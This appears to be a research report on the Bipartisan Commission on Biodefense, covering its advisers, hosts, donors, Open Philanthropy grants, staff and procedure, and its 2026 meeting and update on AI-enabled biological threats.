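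Parker's position shows how an adviser's expertise can overlap with an employer's interests. Besides his university post, he was principal investigator of a Texas A&M center that HHS had set up to help develop and manufacture defenses against pandemics and other threats, as Vital Record reported. The 2015 Blueprint called for more federal money for such products. There is no evidence that Parker steered the panel toward this recommendation, and anyone expert enough to advise the panel probably had some professional interest in what it recommended. The panel disclosed the university's support in an appendix, but the page naming its ex officio members listed their degrees and not their employers.

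An ex officio seat also lets the Commission bring in someone with a strong party background without upsetting the balance between commissioners. Troy had worked for the Republican senator John Ashcroft, the 2004 Bush-Cheney campaign and Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, according to the Commission's *The Honorable Tevi Troy*. As a seventh commissioner in 2015, he would have given Republicans a majority. A Democrat could call this use of the seat a loophole, especially since the Commission's biographies of Alexander, Levinson and Parker show no comparable work for Democratic politicians. Advisers can't put their names to recommendations, which limits the concern, but they can still have a good deal of influence by reviewing the analysis behind them.

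### Panjabi's promotion

Ex officio membership can serve as a trial period for future commissioners, though only one person is known to have used it that way. Raj Panjabi, a physician, was senior director for global health security and biodefense in the Biden White House until August 2023, and became an ex officio member that November. In the Commission's announcement, *Former Head of White House Global Health Security and Biodefense Dr. Raj* (2023), Asha George said that his perspectives had always been helpful, which suggests that he and the Commission already knew each other well. He had helped carry out the National Biodefense Strategy, which the Commission had spent years asking for.

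Panjabi was promoted to commissioner on 4 February 2026, almost 27 months later. Ridge said he was thrilled to welcome him "to the dais in his new capacity as a commissioner," and Shalala called him "one of our next generation leaders" (Atlantic Council (2026)). By then Panjabi was a senior partner at Flagship Pioneering, a company that creates and funds biotechnology businesses, and taught at Harvard Medical School.

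This lets both sides find out, with little commitment, whether an appointment will work. The Commission could see how Panjabi behaved in meetings before letting him speak for it, and he could see how much of his time the work would take. But the Commission does not seem to have planned the promotion from the start. Lieberman's death in March 2024 left it short of Democrats, and Panjabi was already attending its meetings. It added Anna Eshoo first and waited nearly two years to promote him. None of the original seven has become a commissioner.

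### From eight members to three

The 2024 Blueprint from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense lists eight ex officio members: the original seven, who had stayed together for almost nine years, and Panjabi, who joined later. The Commission's report on toxins, two years later, lists only Karesh, Levinson and Libby.

Two of the five departures have a likely explanation: Panjabi became a commissioner, and Parker took a White House post in 2025. Parker apparently left on good terms, since the toxins report thanks him for his work on the subject. The Commission has published no reason for the departures of Alexander, Poste and Troy. The Atlantic Council's page about the Commission has a heading for former ex officio members but does not explain why anyone left.

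The change of host is one possible cause of the decline. Hudson was still the fiscal sponsor in May 2024, when the Commission had its full eight advisers, and the number fell around the time the Commission moved to the Atlantic Council. If Alexander and Troy held their places partly as representatives of the old sponsors, the Commission had less reason to keep them after the move. But Libby, who had been the most senior Hudson official among the advisers, stayed, and Troy's biography on the Commission's old website already identified him with the Ronald Reagan Institute instead of Hudson. The three advisers who remained in May 2026 had all served since 2015, so the Atlantic Council had not added an expert of its own.

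The Commission may also have needed its advisers less. Margaret Hamburg and Panjabi are both physicians who have held senior health posts in government, so the commissioners now have some of the expertise that the founding commissioners lacked. This wouldn't explain why the Commission let its specialists on terrorism and military medicine go without replacing them. Some advisers may simply have tired of attending meetings after a decade, particularly without much pay or public credit.

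The smaller group has a narrower range of expertise. Karesh is the only one of the original three veterinarians left, although one of the main recommendations in the toxins report concerns contamination of food and animal feed. The staff can still consult outside specialists on each report, but those specialists won't have followed the Commission's earlier arguments.

### The EcoHealth Alliance case

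An adviser lends the Commission knowledge and reputation, and part of that reputation depends on the adviser's employer, which the Commission doesn't control. One test case is EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group that studies diseases passing from animals to people. Karesh was its executive vice president for health and policy when he joined the panel and still held that post in March 2024, according to the podcast episode *William Karesh, DVM* (Pastor and Karesh, 2024).

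EcoHealth had received federal grants for virus research and had passed part of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. This put it at the center of the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. On 15 May 2024, HHS suspended the group from federal funding programs and proposed to debar it, which would exclude it for a fixed period (*Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, 2024). The evidence in HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc. (EHA)* (2024) included a January 2023 audit in which the department's inspector general criticized the monitoring of grants and of the money passed on to other institutions.

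HHS concluded that EcoHealth had failed to monitor virus growth adequately in experiments at the Wuhan institute. It also said the group had not reported that viruses appeared to exceed the growth limit in its grant, and had not supplied requested information on time. KTVZ's *US government suspends funding for virus research group at center of Covid-19* reported that EcoHealth said it strongly disagreed and would contest the debarment. These findings about supervision and reporting did not settle where the pandemic began.

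The process took eight months. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) shows that EcoHealth and its president, Peter Daszak, replied in July 2024 and proposed a settlement in September. HHS issued an amended notice in December and received further replies in January. On 17 January, HHS (2025) announced that it had debarred both for five years, a term also reported in Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025). EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak earlier that month. The Republican-led committee that had investigated EcoHealth and Daszak celebrated the result in the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak After COVID Select Reveals* (2025).

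HHS did not debar Karesh, and the case is not evidence that he did anything wrong. It still matters to the Commission because opponents rarely make such distinctions, and anyone who wanted to discredit the Commission with Republicans could have pointed out that an EcoHealth executive advised it. The 2015 Blueprint also cited two papers on emerging diseases that Daszak co-wrote, one of them in *Nature*.

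There is no record of the suspension or debarment affecting the Commission. The Commission listed Karesh in the Blueprint it published in May 2024, the month of the suspension, and again in the toxins report sixteen months after the debarment. Between those two publications, the Atlantic Council agreed to become its host. This is only weak evidence that the connection did no harm, because a congressional office could have turned down a meeting without any public record of it.

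The advisers' second-tier status may have protected the Commission from some criticism. Few people outside the field know who they are, and a commissioner from EcoHealth questioning witnesses about laboratory safety would have been much harder to overlook. The Commission's habit of printing only names and degrees probably helped too, but that is a poor defense for a body that depends on trust. If every report listed each adviser's employer, critics would find an awkward connection sooner, but they couldn't accuse the Commission of leaving it out.

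## Host institutions, donors and budget

The Commission has always relied on other organizations to host it and hold its money. It has had at least four such partners since 2014, and they have very different reputations in Washington.

### What a host and a fiscal sponsor do

A host such as the Hudson Institute gives a project rooms, publicity and the use of its name. It benefits if the project succeeds, and it may claim some of the credit. Hudson's president, Kenneth Weinstein, appeared with Ridge and Lieberman at the launch of the 2015 Blueprint, and Hudson quoted him as saying that the idea of a national commission on bioterrorism came from Hudson. The Blueprint credits Robert Kadlec with the idea. Both accounts could be true if Kadlec worked it out with people at Hudson.

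A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives gifts for a project that isn't itself a charity. Projects use one because Americans can usually deduct a gift from their taxable income only if it goes to a tax-exempt organization, and foundations also find it simpler to give to such organizations. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Support Us* page, small donors mailed checks to its fiscal sponsor, New Venture Fund, at a post office box in Baltimore, and wrote the Commission's name on the memo line. New Venture Fund then supplied the tax receipts.

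The sponsor is legally responsible for the money, so it has to make sure the project spends it on charitable purposes. It usually charges a fee. Its tax status also restricts the project, because American charities may not support candidates for office and may do only limited lobbying.

### From Hudson to the Atlantic Council

The Commission announced its move to the Atlantic Council but seems to have made its earlier changes quietly. The dates below come from its documents and those of its partners.

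| Organization | Role | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hudson Institute | Host | From December 2014 |
| Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies, at the Potomac Institute | Host, alongside Hudson | From December 2014 to at least spring 2016 |
| Potomac Institute for Policy Studies | Received a grant on the panel's behalf | August 2016 |
| Hudson Institute | Fiscal sponsor | Probably by 2021, until at least July 2024 |
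| New Venture Fund | Fiscal sponsor | Probably from late 2024 |
| Atlantic Council | Host | Since September 2025 |

At first the two hosts shared the work. *The Potomac Institute Hosts the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense*, from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, listed Yonah Alexander, the Inter-University Center's director and an ex officio member, as the study's contact. In 2016 Open Philanthropy sent its second grant through the Potomac Institute, so the institute was doing at least part of a fiscal sponsor's job.

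Hudson later took over this role, though the exact date is unclear. The Commission already thanked Hudson as its fiscal sponsor in a report on how its first recommendations would have affected the early response to COVID-19, which it attached to its testimony to Congress (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2023). It did so again in the 2024 Blueprint.

The change to New Venture Fund is even harder to date. The page that names it is undated, and most of its text seems to be older than the 2024 Blueprint. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2024) called Hudson its "current fiscal sponsor" in a press release on 10 July 2024. Its *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025) shows that by 7 January 2025 it had dropped Hudson from the standard paragraph at the end of its press releases. New Venture Fund therefore probably took over between those dates.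 The donor page on the Commission's old website still lists Hudson as the fiscal sponsor.

The Atlantic Council announced on 25 September 2025 that the Commission would become an initiative within its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. It did not explain why the Commission had moved or mention a fiscal sponsor. Because the Commission is now part of the Council, a larger tax-exempt organization, the Council presumably receives and manages its money directly. Asha George remained director and brought her staff, so the move changed the Commission's affiliation more than its daily work.

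### How each host looks to the two parties

A congressional aide who has never heard of the Commission may well look up its host before reading one of its reports. For the first ten years, that host was the Hudson Institute, which most people in Washington regard as conservative. Hudson's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) describes experts who "build policies that keep America strong and our enemies at bay," and the first recent guest it names is Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House. Hudson's critics on the left consider it hawkish and object to the money it takes from defense contractors.

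The commission's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, might worry Republicans. It grew out of work by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz has spent tens of millions of dollars helping Democratic candidates. As a conservative host, Hudson roughly balanced those ties, whether or not anyone planned it.

New Venture Fund upset that balance. It describes itself as nonpartisan and sponsors projects on many subjects, but for years Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm with many liberal clients, managed it alongside a sister organization that spends heavily on Democratic causes. Republicans in Congress and conservative watchdog groups have attacked the network as a channel for "dark money," political spending whose original source is hidden. There is no sign that New Venture Fund influenced the Commission's work, and few people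 read the small print on a donation page. It was still an odd choice for a group that needed Republicans' trust, especially when Republicans were about to take control of the White House and both houses of Congress.

The Atlantic Council is closer to the center. Its Scowcroft Center is named after Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two Republican presidents, Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush. The Council describes the center as nonpartisan and committed to "US leadership in cooperation with allies and partners." Politicians of both parties would have found that description uncontroversial in 2005. Twenty years later, many of President Trump's supporters distrusted that kind of foreign policy, and the Council's critics on the left and right also complained about its funding from foreign governments and large companies.

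The new host therefore has the same weakness as the Republican commissioners. Adding a right-leaning host alongside the Atlantic Council might reassure Republican offices the chairs can't reach. The Study Panel also had two hosts in its first years.

The move may also change what the Commission works on. Before the move, the Commission concentrated on federal policy, where its members have the most influence. The Atlantic Council said it would extend the Commission's reach to other countries, and Shalala said she looked forward to expanding the Commission's efforts internationally.

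### What the money was for

In its account of its first grant, Open Philanthropy put the Study Panel's expected budget at about $570,000. A year later it published a rough budget for the next phase, through the end of 2017, but gave only percentages.

| Item | 2015 plan | 2016 plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honoraria | $196,000 (34%) | 17% |
| Staff salaries | $102,500 (18%) | 49% |
| Publicity | $104,000 (18%) | 16% |
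| Everything else | About $167,500 (29%), including travel, refreshments and meeting costs | 18%: policy support 9%, travel 4%, administration 3%, catering 2% |

Honoraria are payments for taking part in an event. An equal split among the six commissioners would have given each about $8,200 per meeting, or nearly $33,000 for all four. Many former cabinet secretaries charge more than that for a single speech. Still, the panel expected to spend almost twice as much on its commissioners as on the people who wrote the report.

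This made some sense for a temporary project that needed well-known people for a few days and a small staff for less than a year. Once the panel decided to continue, it had to pay people to write more reports and visit congressional offices, and salaries became the largest item. The commissioners probably didn't take a pay cut. If the 2016 budget was about the same size as the original $1.3 million grant, honoraria would have come to about $221,000 and salaries to about $637,000.

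Publicity took a large share of both budgets. In 2015 the money paid for public relations firms and a press conference to launch the report. Open Philanthropy chose the size of its first grant partly to pay for all the planned outreach and to encourage the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense to think of more. The panel later credited the press conference with generating 129,462,196 "media impressions," which count each outlet's possible audience rather than the people who read or watched the coverage. The 2016 plan included a communications firm and a government relations firm to help the panel meet more people in Congress.

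Open Philanthropy's later grant pages do not include budgets, so an outsider can't tell whether the commissioners still receive honoraria or how large they are. A legislator might reasonably treat Ridge's endorsement a little differently if he received even a modest fee for each meeting.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

The Study Panel nearly ran out of money after two meetings. By early February 2015 it had raised about $125,000, less than half of what it needed, and it had to delay its third meeting. Its staff told Open Philanthropy that they would have to pause unless more money arrived. In mid-February, Good Ventures indicated that it would cover the shortfall. Open Philanthropy guessed that without this help the panel would have canceled its last two meetings and tried to publish a limited version of the report. The delayed meeting supports that guess, although donors have some incentive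 to think their own grants were essential.

The foundation has renewed its support ever since.

| Date | Amount | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2015 | $300,000 | Initial activities |
| August 2016 | $1,300,000 | Through the end of 2017 |
| February 2017 | $500,000 | Addition to the 2016 grant |
| January 2018 | $2,588,162 | Two years |
| February 2020 | $2,970,000 | Two grants; total updated in October 2020 |
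| December 2021 | $1,350,000 | No period given |
| July 2022 | $5,200,000 | Two years |
| 2024 or 2025 | $4,600,000 | Two grants over two years |
| **Total** | **$18,808,162** | |

Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense General Support 2024* (2024) confirms that the last award was $4.6 million and describes it as the sum of two grants. The list of related grants in Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2020) labels the same award 2025. Counting the 2024 and 2025 listings as separate awards would overstate the total by $4.6 million.

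When the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2022) announced the $5.2 million award, it described it as its fifth grant from Open Philanthropy and put the foundation's total support at more than $13 million. The foundation's pages list seven entries up to then, totaling about $14.2 million. The Commission may have counted some additions as part of earlier grants, and "more than $13 million" is still true.

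The two most recent awards work out at $2.6 million and $2.3 million a year, more than four times the whole budget planned for 2015. This is not necessarily the Commission's full income, because other donors also contribute. But in the 2022 announcement Ridge called the foundation's support "absolutely critical," and the Atlantic Council named only Open Philanthropy when it described the Commission's funding in 2025. (The foundation has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.)

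### Companies that sell biodefense products

All of the panel's early funding came from the biodefense industry, according to Open Philanthropy. This probably included the $125,000 the panel had raised by February 2015. Even at $8,000 per person, the low end of the planned rate, honoraria for the first two meetings would have come to $96,000. If the panel paid its commissioners promptly, most or all of these honoraria came from companies with an interest in the panel's recommendations.

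By October the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense could report support from universities and foundations as well as industry. The Commission's donor page names two current donors, Open Philanthropy and the vaccine maker Bavarian Nordic, and a longer list of past ones. These are the companies on the two lists whose business is easiest to connect with the Commission's work:

| Company | Relevant products |
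| --- | --- |
| Bavarian Nordic | Vaccine against smallpox and mpox |
| Emergent | Vaccines against anthrax and smallpox |
| SIGA | Antiviral drug for smallpox |
| Elusys Therapeutics | Antibody treatment for anthrax |
| PharmAthene | Experimental anthrax vaccine |
| Luminex | Diagnostic tests |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Medicines for people and vaccines for animals |

The gene therapy company REGENXBIO and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the industry's main trade association, also donated. Other past donors include Texas A&M University, Colorado State University, the Smith Richardson Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the MESH Coalition and the Emergency Services Coalition for Medical Preparedness. Dalrymple & Associates and HWC, also past donors, are harder for an outsider to identify. The page gives no amounts or dates.

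The objection to this money is that several companies that helped pay for the Study Panel's work stood to benefit from its advice. The panel told Congress to spend more on products such as anthrax vaccines. Hardly anyone buys these vaccines privately, so the companies that make them depend on governments, above all the US government.

The conflict was more obvious for Jim Greenwood, one of the six people who issued the 2015 recommendations. He remained president of BIO until 2020, so he was paid to represent companies that some of those recommendations would help. In BIO's press release welcoming the first meeting, *Blue Ribbon Study Panel will provide crucial guidance*, he spoke for the association and looked forward to working with "my fellow panelists" in the same statement.

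The subjects of later reports also overlap with the donors' interests. The Commission has published work on smallpox and diagnostics; Bavarian Nordic and SIGA sell smallpox products, and Luminex sells diagnostic tests. It has also published work on threats to agriculture and the role of land-grant universities, which began as colleges of farming and engineering and include Texas A&M and Colorado State.

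But this may not mean much. Only a few companies and universities specialize in biodefense, so almost any thorough series of reports on it would cover some of their work. A panel studying why the country had too few vaccines would also have to talk to vaccine makers. Nobody hid Greenwood's job, and he was one of six panel members. The panel's most prominent proposals in 2015 were about White House leadership and a national strategy, neither of which would directly increase vaccine sales.

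If industry gave about $125,000 in the first few months, it would have had to give far more since then to approach the foundation's $18.8 million. The Commission hasn't published the figures that would show whether it did. Without them, critics can point to seven makers of drugs, vaccines and tests on the donor lists, and readers can't tell how much those companies gave. The Commission could answer much of the criticism by listing what each donor gave and when, and by requiring commissioners to stay out of recommendations that affect their employers.

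### Dependence on one foundation

Open Philanthropy's money greatly reduced the Commission's dependence on industry but made it much more dependent on the foundation itself. The foundation doesn't sell vaccines, but it has firm views about which biological dangers matter most.

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, has criticized the foundation's effect on the field. *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and discusses her argument. Lentzos thinks that worldwide biological catastrophes are among the least likely dangers, and that the foundation's money is drawing experienced researchers toward them and away from more probable ones. She also objects that the foundation became powerful in international biosecurity policy faster than scholars could study its effects. According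 to the post, her argument rests partly on the assumption that governments are at least nominally accountable to their citizens, while a foundation is not.

The writer had talked to biosecurity researchers and found them excited about a major new funder but wary of how suddenly it had changed which research could get money. Some established researchers had changed their focus. A commenter who advises philanthropists and admitted to being biased replied that every source of money pushes research in some direction, and that governments often neglect dangers beyond the next election. The forum's users are mostly sympathetic to the foundation's approach, so their replies are not a fair sample of the field. Lentzos was also writing about biosecurity in general, and her argument isn't evidence that anyone changed a Commission report.

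In 2015 Open Philanthropy openly described where it and the panel might disagree. It guessed that the panel would put national defense first, while Open Philanthropy preferred to judge policies by their benefit to people everywhere. It also expected to care more than the panel did about germs that could cause a pandemic, and less about weapons such as anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. It thought it possible, though unlikely, that it would oppose some of the panel's recommendations. It still made the grant because it expected most of the recommendations to improve on existing policy.

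The foundation accepted a similar risk in 2016. The panel planned to concentrate on three to five of its 33 recommendations but would not choose them until after the grant. Open Philanthropy called this its main concern, but it was enthusiastic about most of the 33 and gave the money as general support, which the panel could spend as it saw fit. A donor that wanted to dictate the agenda would probably have asked to see the short list first.

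In 2015 Open Philanthropy said it lacked the expertise to decide which biosecurity policies deserved priority, and it hoped the panel's conclusions would help it choose its own grants.

The Commission's later work gives some support to both sides. It has kept working on subjects that the foundation said it ranked lower. Its 2026 report on toxins covers poisons that can't spread from person to person, and *Battle Rattle* (2025) deals with protecting the armed forces. Its best-known proposal, the Apollo Program, is much closer to the foundation's concerns, but the Commission published it in January 2021, when almost everyone in the field was thinking about pandemics. On its fundraising page, the Commission describes "a long-term emphasis on reducing catastrophic risk to the Nation." That is close to the foundation's own emphasis, although the foundation would probably refer to "the world" instead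 of "the Nation." The international work planned at the Atlantic Council would narrow that difference, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the foundation asked for the move.

Open Philanthropy and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense have had fairly close contact. Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy program officer, attended the panel's first three meetings before the foundation made its first grant. Open Philanthropy named Andrew Snyder-Beattie as the investigator for the 2020 grants, and the Commission thanked him and eighteen other people in the 2024 Blueprint for "assistance and support," without saying what he had done. He may only have handled the grant, but a hostile reader would notice a donor's employee in the acknowledgments.

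The foundation probably has more influence through renewals than through any direct request. Several of its grants have covered two years, so the Commission's leaders have regularly had to think about the next one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would look at the quality of the reports, press attention, congressional hearings and whether the government adopted the recommendations. These criteria favor useful and visible work on any subject, but they could still make the staff reluctant to spend a year on a problem they know the donor considers minor.

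More large donors would reduce this pressure, but the panel had trouble finding them from the beginning, and Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that few other foundations worked on biosecurity. If Open Philanthropy stopped giving, Bavarian Nordic would be the only donor left on the Commission's list of current donors.

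## The staff, and how a public meeting becomes a recommendation

Salaries were the largest item in the Study Panel's 2016 budget plan, but they paid for very few people. The names in the table come from five reports by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and its predecessor: the 2015 Blueprint, *Biodefense in Crisis*, the 2024 Blueprint, *Battle Rattle* and the 2026 toxins report.

| Date | Director | Other staff |
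| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2015 | Ellen Carlin and Asha George, co-directors | Patricia de la Sota, staff assistant; Stephanie Marks, intern |
| March 2021 | Asha George | Robert Bradley, policy associate; John O'Brien, research associate; Patricia de la Sota, operations manager |
| April 2024 | Asha George | Ambika Bumb, deputy executive director; Robert Bradley, policy principal; John O'Brien, research principal; Patricia de la Sota, operations manager |
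| May 2025 | Asha George | Ambika Bumb, deputy executive director; Robert Bradley, policy principal; John O'Brien, research principal; Wendy Villalta, program manager |
| May 2026 | Asha George | Robert Bradley and John O'Brien, associate directors; Wendy Villalta, assistant director |

The titles have become grander while the staff has stayed about the same size. In May 2026, four people worked for ten commissioners.

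### Two directors from the same committee

George and Carlin ran the staff together until January 2018, when George became the only director, according to HSToday. Both had worked for the House Committee on Homeland Security. The majority and minority parties on a congressional committee hire separate staffs, and that committee's transcript of the panel's November 2015 hearing lists a director for each. George and Carlin could therefore have come from opposite parties, as the panel's chairs did.

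George almost certainly worked for the Democrats. She was a senior professional staffer and a subcommittee staff director in the 110th and 111th Congresses (2007 to the start of 2011), according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Asha M. George, DrPH*. Democrats controlled the House throughout. She later served on the Biden transition team that reviewed the Department of Homeland Security, according to her National Academies biography.

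Carlin's party is harder to establish. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists her first job as senior professional staff for the committee, but both parties use that title. (It also lists a post at EcoHealth Alliance, where the ex officio member William Karesh worked.) The evidence is too weak to conclude that the Study Panel paired a Democrat with a Republican on its staff. If it did, the pairing ended in 2018, and the Commission has had a single director with Democratic ties since then.

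Republican offices could hold this against the Commission, since they probably deal with its staff more often than with its chairs. But George testified to a Republican-controlled committee in February 2023, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced in September 2025 that she would testify to another about attacks on food and agriculture. Either party on a committee can suggest witnesses, so Republicans may not have asked for her. Her background as an Army intelligence officer, paratrooper and veteran of the first Gulf War may also help with members who care about defense.

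George manages the Commission and has gradually become a public voice for it. In May 2025 she spoke for more than an hour in what the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) called its first annual State of National Biodefense address. She also sits on the editorial board of HSToday, which regularly carries the Commission's announcements.

### Questions, reading and witnesses

The Commission describes its procedure in an appendix to its major reports, and the description has changed little since 2015. The work starts with research questions. For the 2015 Blueprint, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense asked five:

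- Are the country's priorities correct?
- Do its investments match the challenge?
- Would it be enough to move existing money around, or is new money needed?
- What has brought a significant return on investment?
- What else should the country be doing?

The Commission used the same five questions, almost word for word, in 2024. Three of them are about money, yet the Commission says it used no statistical or other quantitative methods to answer them. A recommendation to spend more on vaccines therefore rests on the judgment of experienced people, with no estimate of how many lives another billion dollars would save, or whether air samplers would save more. For the toxins report, the Commission asked eight narrower questions that are easier to answer without such estimates, including why an attacker would choose a toxin over a contagious germ and which toxins criminals and governments have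 already used.

The next step is reading. The 2015 review covered laws and bills, presidential directives, agency budgets, scientific studies, the reports of earlier commissions, and the work of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The review also helped determine the subjects of the four public meetings, so whoever did the reading, presumably mostly the staff, had considerable influence over what the commissioners would hear.

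The Commission held no public meetings between April 2015 and January 2017, then began holding four or five a year. It had held 33 by the time of the 2024 Blueprint. The Commission's agenda for 22 July 2025 is typical. It lists what the commissioners should learn, then allows ten minutes for opening remarks and 65 minutes for the first panel, on leadership. The recording of the whole meeting is nearly five hours long.

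The commissioners question each panel in turn, but each commissioner has little time. If three witnesses spoke for five minutes each, ten commissioners would have five minutes apiece for questions and answers.

One purpose of the July 2025 meeting was to understand the administration's biodefense priorities. The 14 speakers listed with the recording include state and local officials, a retired general, and the head of an international vaccine fund, but nobody then serving in a federal department. In its first four meetings, the Study Panel had heard from two sitting senators, a member of the National Security Council staff, and the director of the federal agency that pays for developing vaccines and drugs against biological threats. A private commission can't require officials to attend, so what it learns about the government at its meetings depends on who is willing to come.

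Some witnesses were also donors. The chief executive of Emergent spoke in April 2015 on a panel about developing and distributing vaccines and drugs. The month before, the chief executive of Elusys had presented the findings of an industry workshop on a similar subject. The Study Panel could easily have noted the overlap beside the speakers' names, but it disclosed its speakers in one appendix and its donors in another, so a reader has to compare the two to notice it.

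The Commission also interviews experts privately. For the 2024 Blueprint, the staff promised not to attribute opinions to the experts' employers, which probably produced franker answers, especially from people in government. But outsiders can't check a report against private interviews the way they can against public testimony.

### From notes to a recommendation

After each meeting, the staff summarize what the speakers said and pick out possible recommendations. In 2015 the Study Panel listed the possible recommendations in a table and matched them to the capabilities in President Bush's 2004 biodefense policy. It then checked each recommendation using further research and interviews and the members' own experience. Outside readers commented on a draft.

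In 2015 the Study Panel wrote that "the Panel" had examined the witnesses' statements. In 2024 the Commission credited this work to the staff, and in the toxins report it said the staff had synthesized the evidence and evaluated the findings in light of the commissioners' experience. The division of labor may have changed, or the Commission may have become more candid about who does the work.

The commissioners then decide what to recommend, but outsiders can see very little of how. The appendices of 2015, 2024 and 2026 give no voting rule or procedure for settling disagreements. Neither Blueprint has a section for dissenting or additional views, and no commissioner appears to have published a dissent from any of the Commission's reports.

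They may sometimes handle disagreement by postponing a subject. At the end of the 2024 Blueprint, the Commission named several topics it wanted to study further before making recommendations, including public trust, immigration and climate change. These topics divide the parties much more than most of biodefense does. They are also difficult, which is the reason the Commission gave for waiting. It did discuss one of them in public, at a meeting of about four hours on climate change in December 2024.

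A finished recommendation usually names the people who should act on it. In 2015 the Study Panel also gave each action a time limit, from under one year to five years, and listed the House and Senate committees that could hold hearings on each subject. The 2024 Blueprint divides its recommendations into 185 action items, and the Commission issued a companion volume, *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024).

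One of those action items shows how the Commission turns a problem into a proposed law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent months negotiating a separate agreement with each state and territory to obtain its data. The Commission recommended that Congress amend the Public Health Service Act to require states and territories in a federal preparedness program to settle these agreements in advance, within a year of the law's passage. A congressional aide could learn from this recommendation which law to amend, whom the change would bind and what deadline to set.

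This precision also makes mistakes easier to see. In the first recommendation of the toxins report, the Commission asks Congress to direct the head of the CIA to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment that represents the views of all the US intelligence agencies. But in the report's summary table, the Commission assigns the action to the director of national intelligence, who normally oversees such estimates, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. An aide would have to call the Commission to find out which it meant. A larger staff might have caught this small mistake.

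The Commission reviewed no classified material for that report, so it relied on published government assessments for its claims about foreign weapons programs. It sensibly asked for an intelligence estimate, since officials with the right clearances could look into what it couldn't. The Commission was more cautious with the 2024 Blueprint, leaving out even unclassified information if adding it would have produced a classified statement. The Study Panel had listed a lack of money for site visits among its limitations in 2015, but the Blueprint did not.

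### The June 2026 meeting on AI

The Commission's work on artificial intelligence shows how quickly the procedure can move. On 4 June 2026 the commissioners met at the Atlantic Council's headquarters to discuss how AI might help someone make a biological weapon and how to prevent that. An early notice from the Atlantic Council described four panels but named no witnesses, so the staff had probably chosen the questions before they finished recruiting witnesses. The table lists the speakers on a later version of the program, the Atlantic Council's *Pandora’s prompt* (2026).

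| Panel | Subject | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt to pathogen | Where AI models could help an attacker, and how developers test and restrict them | Richard Johnson, OpenAI; Justin Taylor, Anthropic |
| The threat actors' new playbook | How AI changes the calculations of governments, terrorists and lone attackers | Kevin Esvelt, MIT; John Parachini, RAND; Ryan Ritterson, formerly of Gryphon Scientific |
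| Beyond the screen | Defenses other than checking orders for synthetic DNA | Allison Berke, RAND; Matt McKnight, Perimeter Systems; Jake Jordan, Nuclear Threat Initiative; Sarah Carter, Federation of American Scientists |
| The engine room | Computing hardware, cloud services and automated research tools | Jonas Sandbrink, Sentinel Bio; Lala Qadir, Microsoft |

Three of the 11 speakers worked for AI companies, and the program lists nobody from the US government. The Atlantic Council had promised "AI developers and model evaluators" for the first panel, but the program lists only the two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If nobody joined them, the commissioners had to question the companies about their own safety tests without an outside evaluator to challenge the answers. Sandbrink, who had helped start the technical work of the UK's AI Security Institute, could have challenged them but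 was on the last panel.

The day before the meeting, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Many companies that make DNA to order already check each order against the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, but no law requires all such companies to do so.

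The Commission announced its decision on 7 July, 33 days after the meeting, in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). AI became the first technology priority added to the original fifteen in the Apollo Program, the Commission's 2021 plan for a large national effort against biological threats. The Study Panel took almost seven months after its last meeting to publish the 2015 Blueprint, but that was a far longer document than the AI update, which has four pages of text and a page of notes.

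### What the update recommends

The update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for investment in six areas:

- AI systems that watch for unusual patterns of disease in people, animals, plants and the environment
- AI tools for diagnosis, for finding new drugs and vaccines, and for planning the response to an outbreak
- forensic tools that help to trace a germ to its source and tell natural sequences from artificial ones
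- watermarks and other ways to identify sequences designed by AI
- secure facilities for testing AI models before their release, including models that anyone can download
- better monitoring of DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and other places where a digital design could become a physical organism

Several of these follow the June program closely. The tools for diagnosis and drug discovery don't match any of the four panels, so they probably came from the staff's research or from the existing Apollo Program. The Commission cites the meeting as a whole but doesn't say which witness suggested what.

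The best-supported warning is about DNA screening. The Commission cites a 2025 study in *Science* in which Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins. According to the Commission, the redesigned proteins kept their function, but most commercial screening programs missed their genetic sequences. This is a good reason to improve screening, and the Commission asks for systems that can adapt. It also cites the companies' open letter but doesn't repeat their request for a legal requirement.

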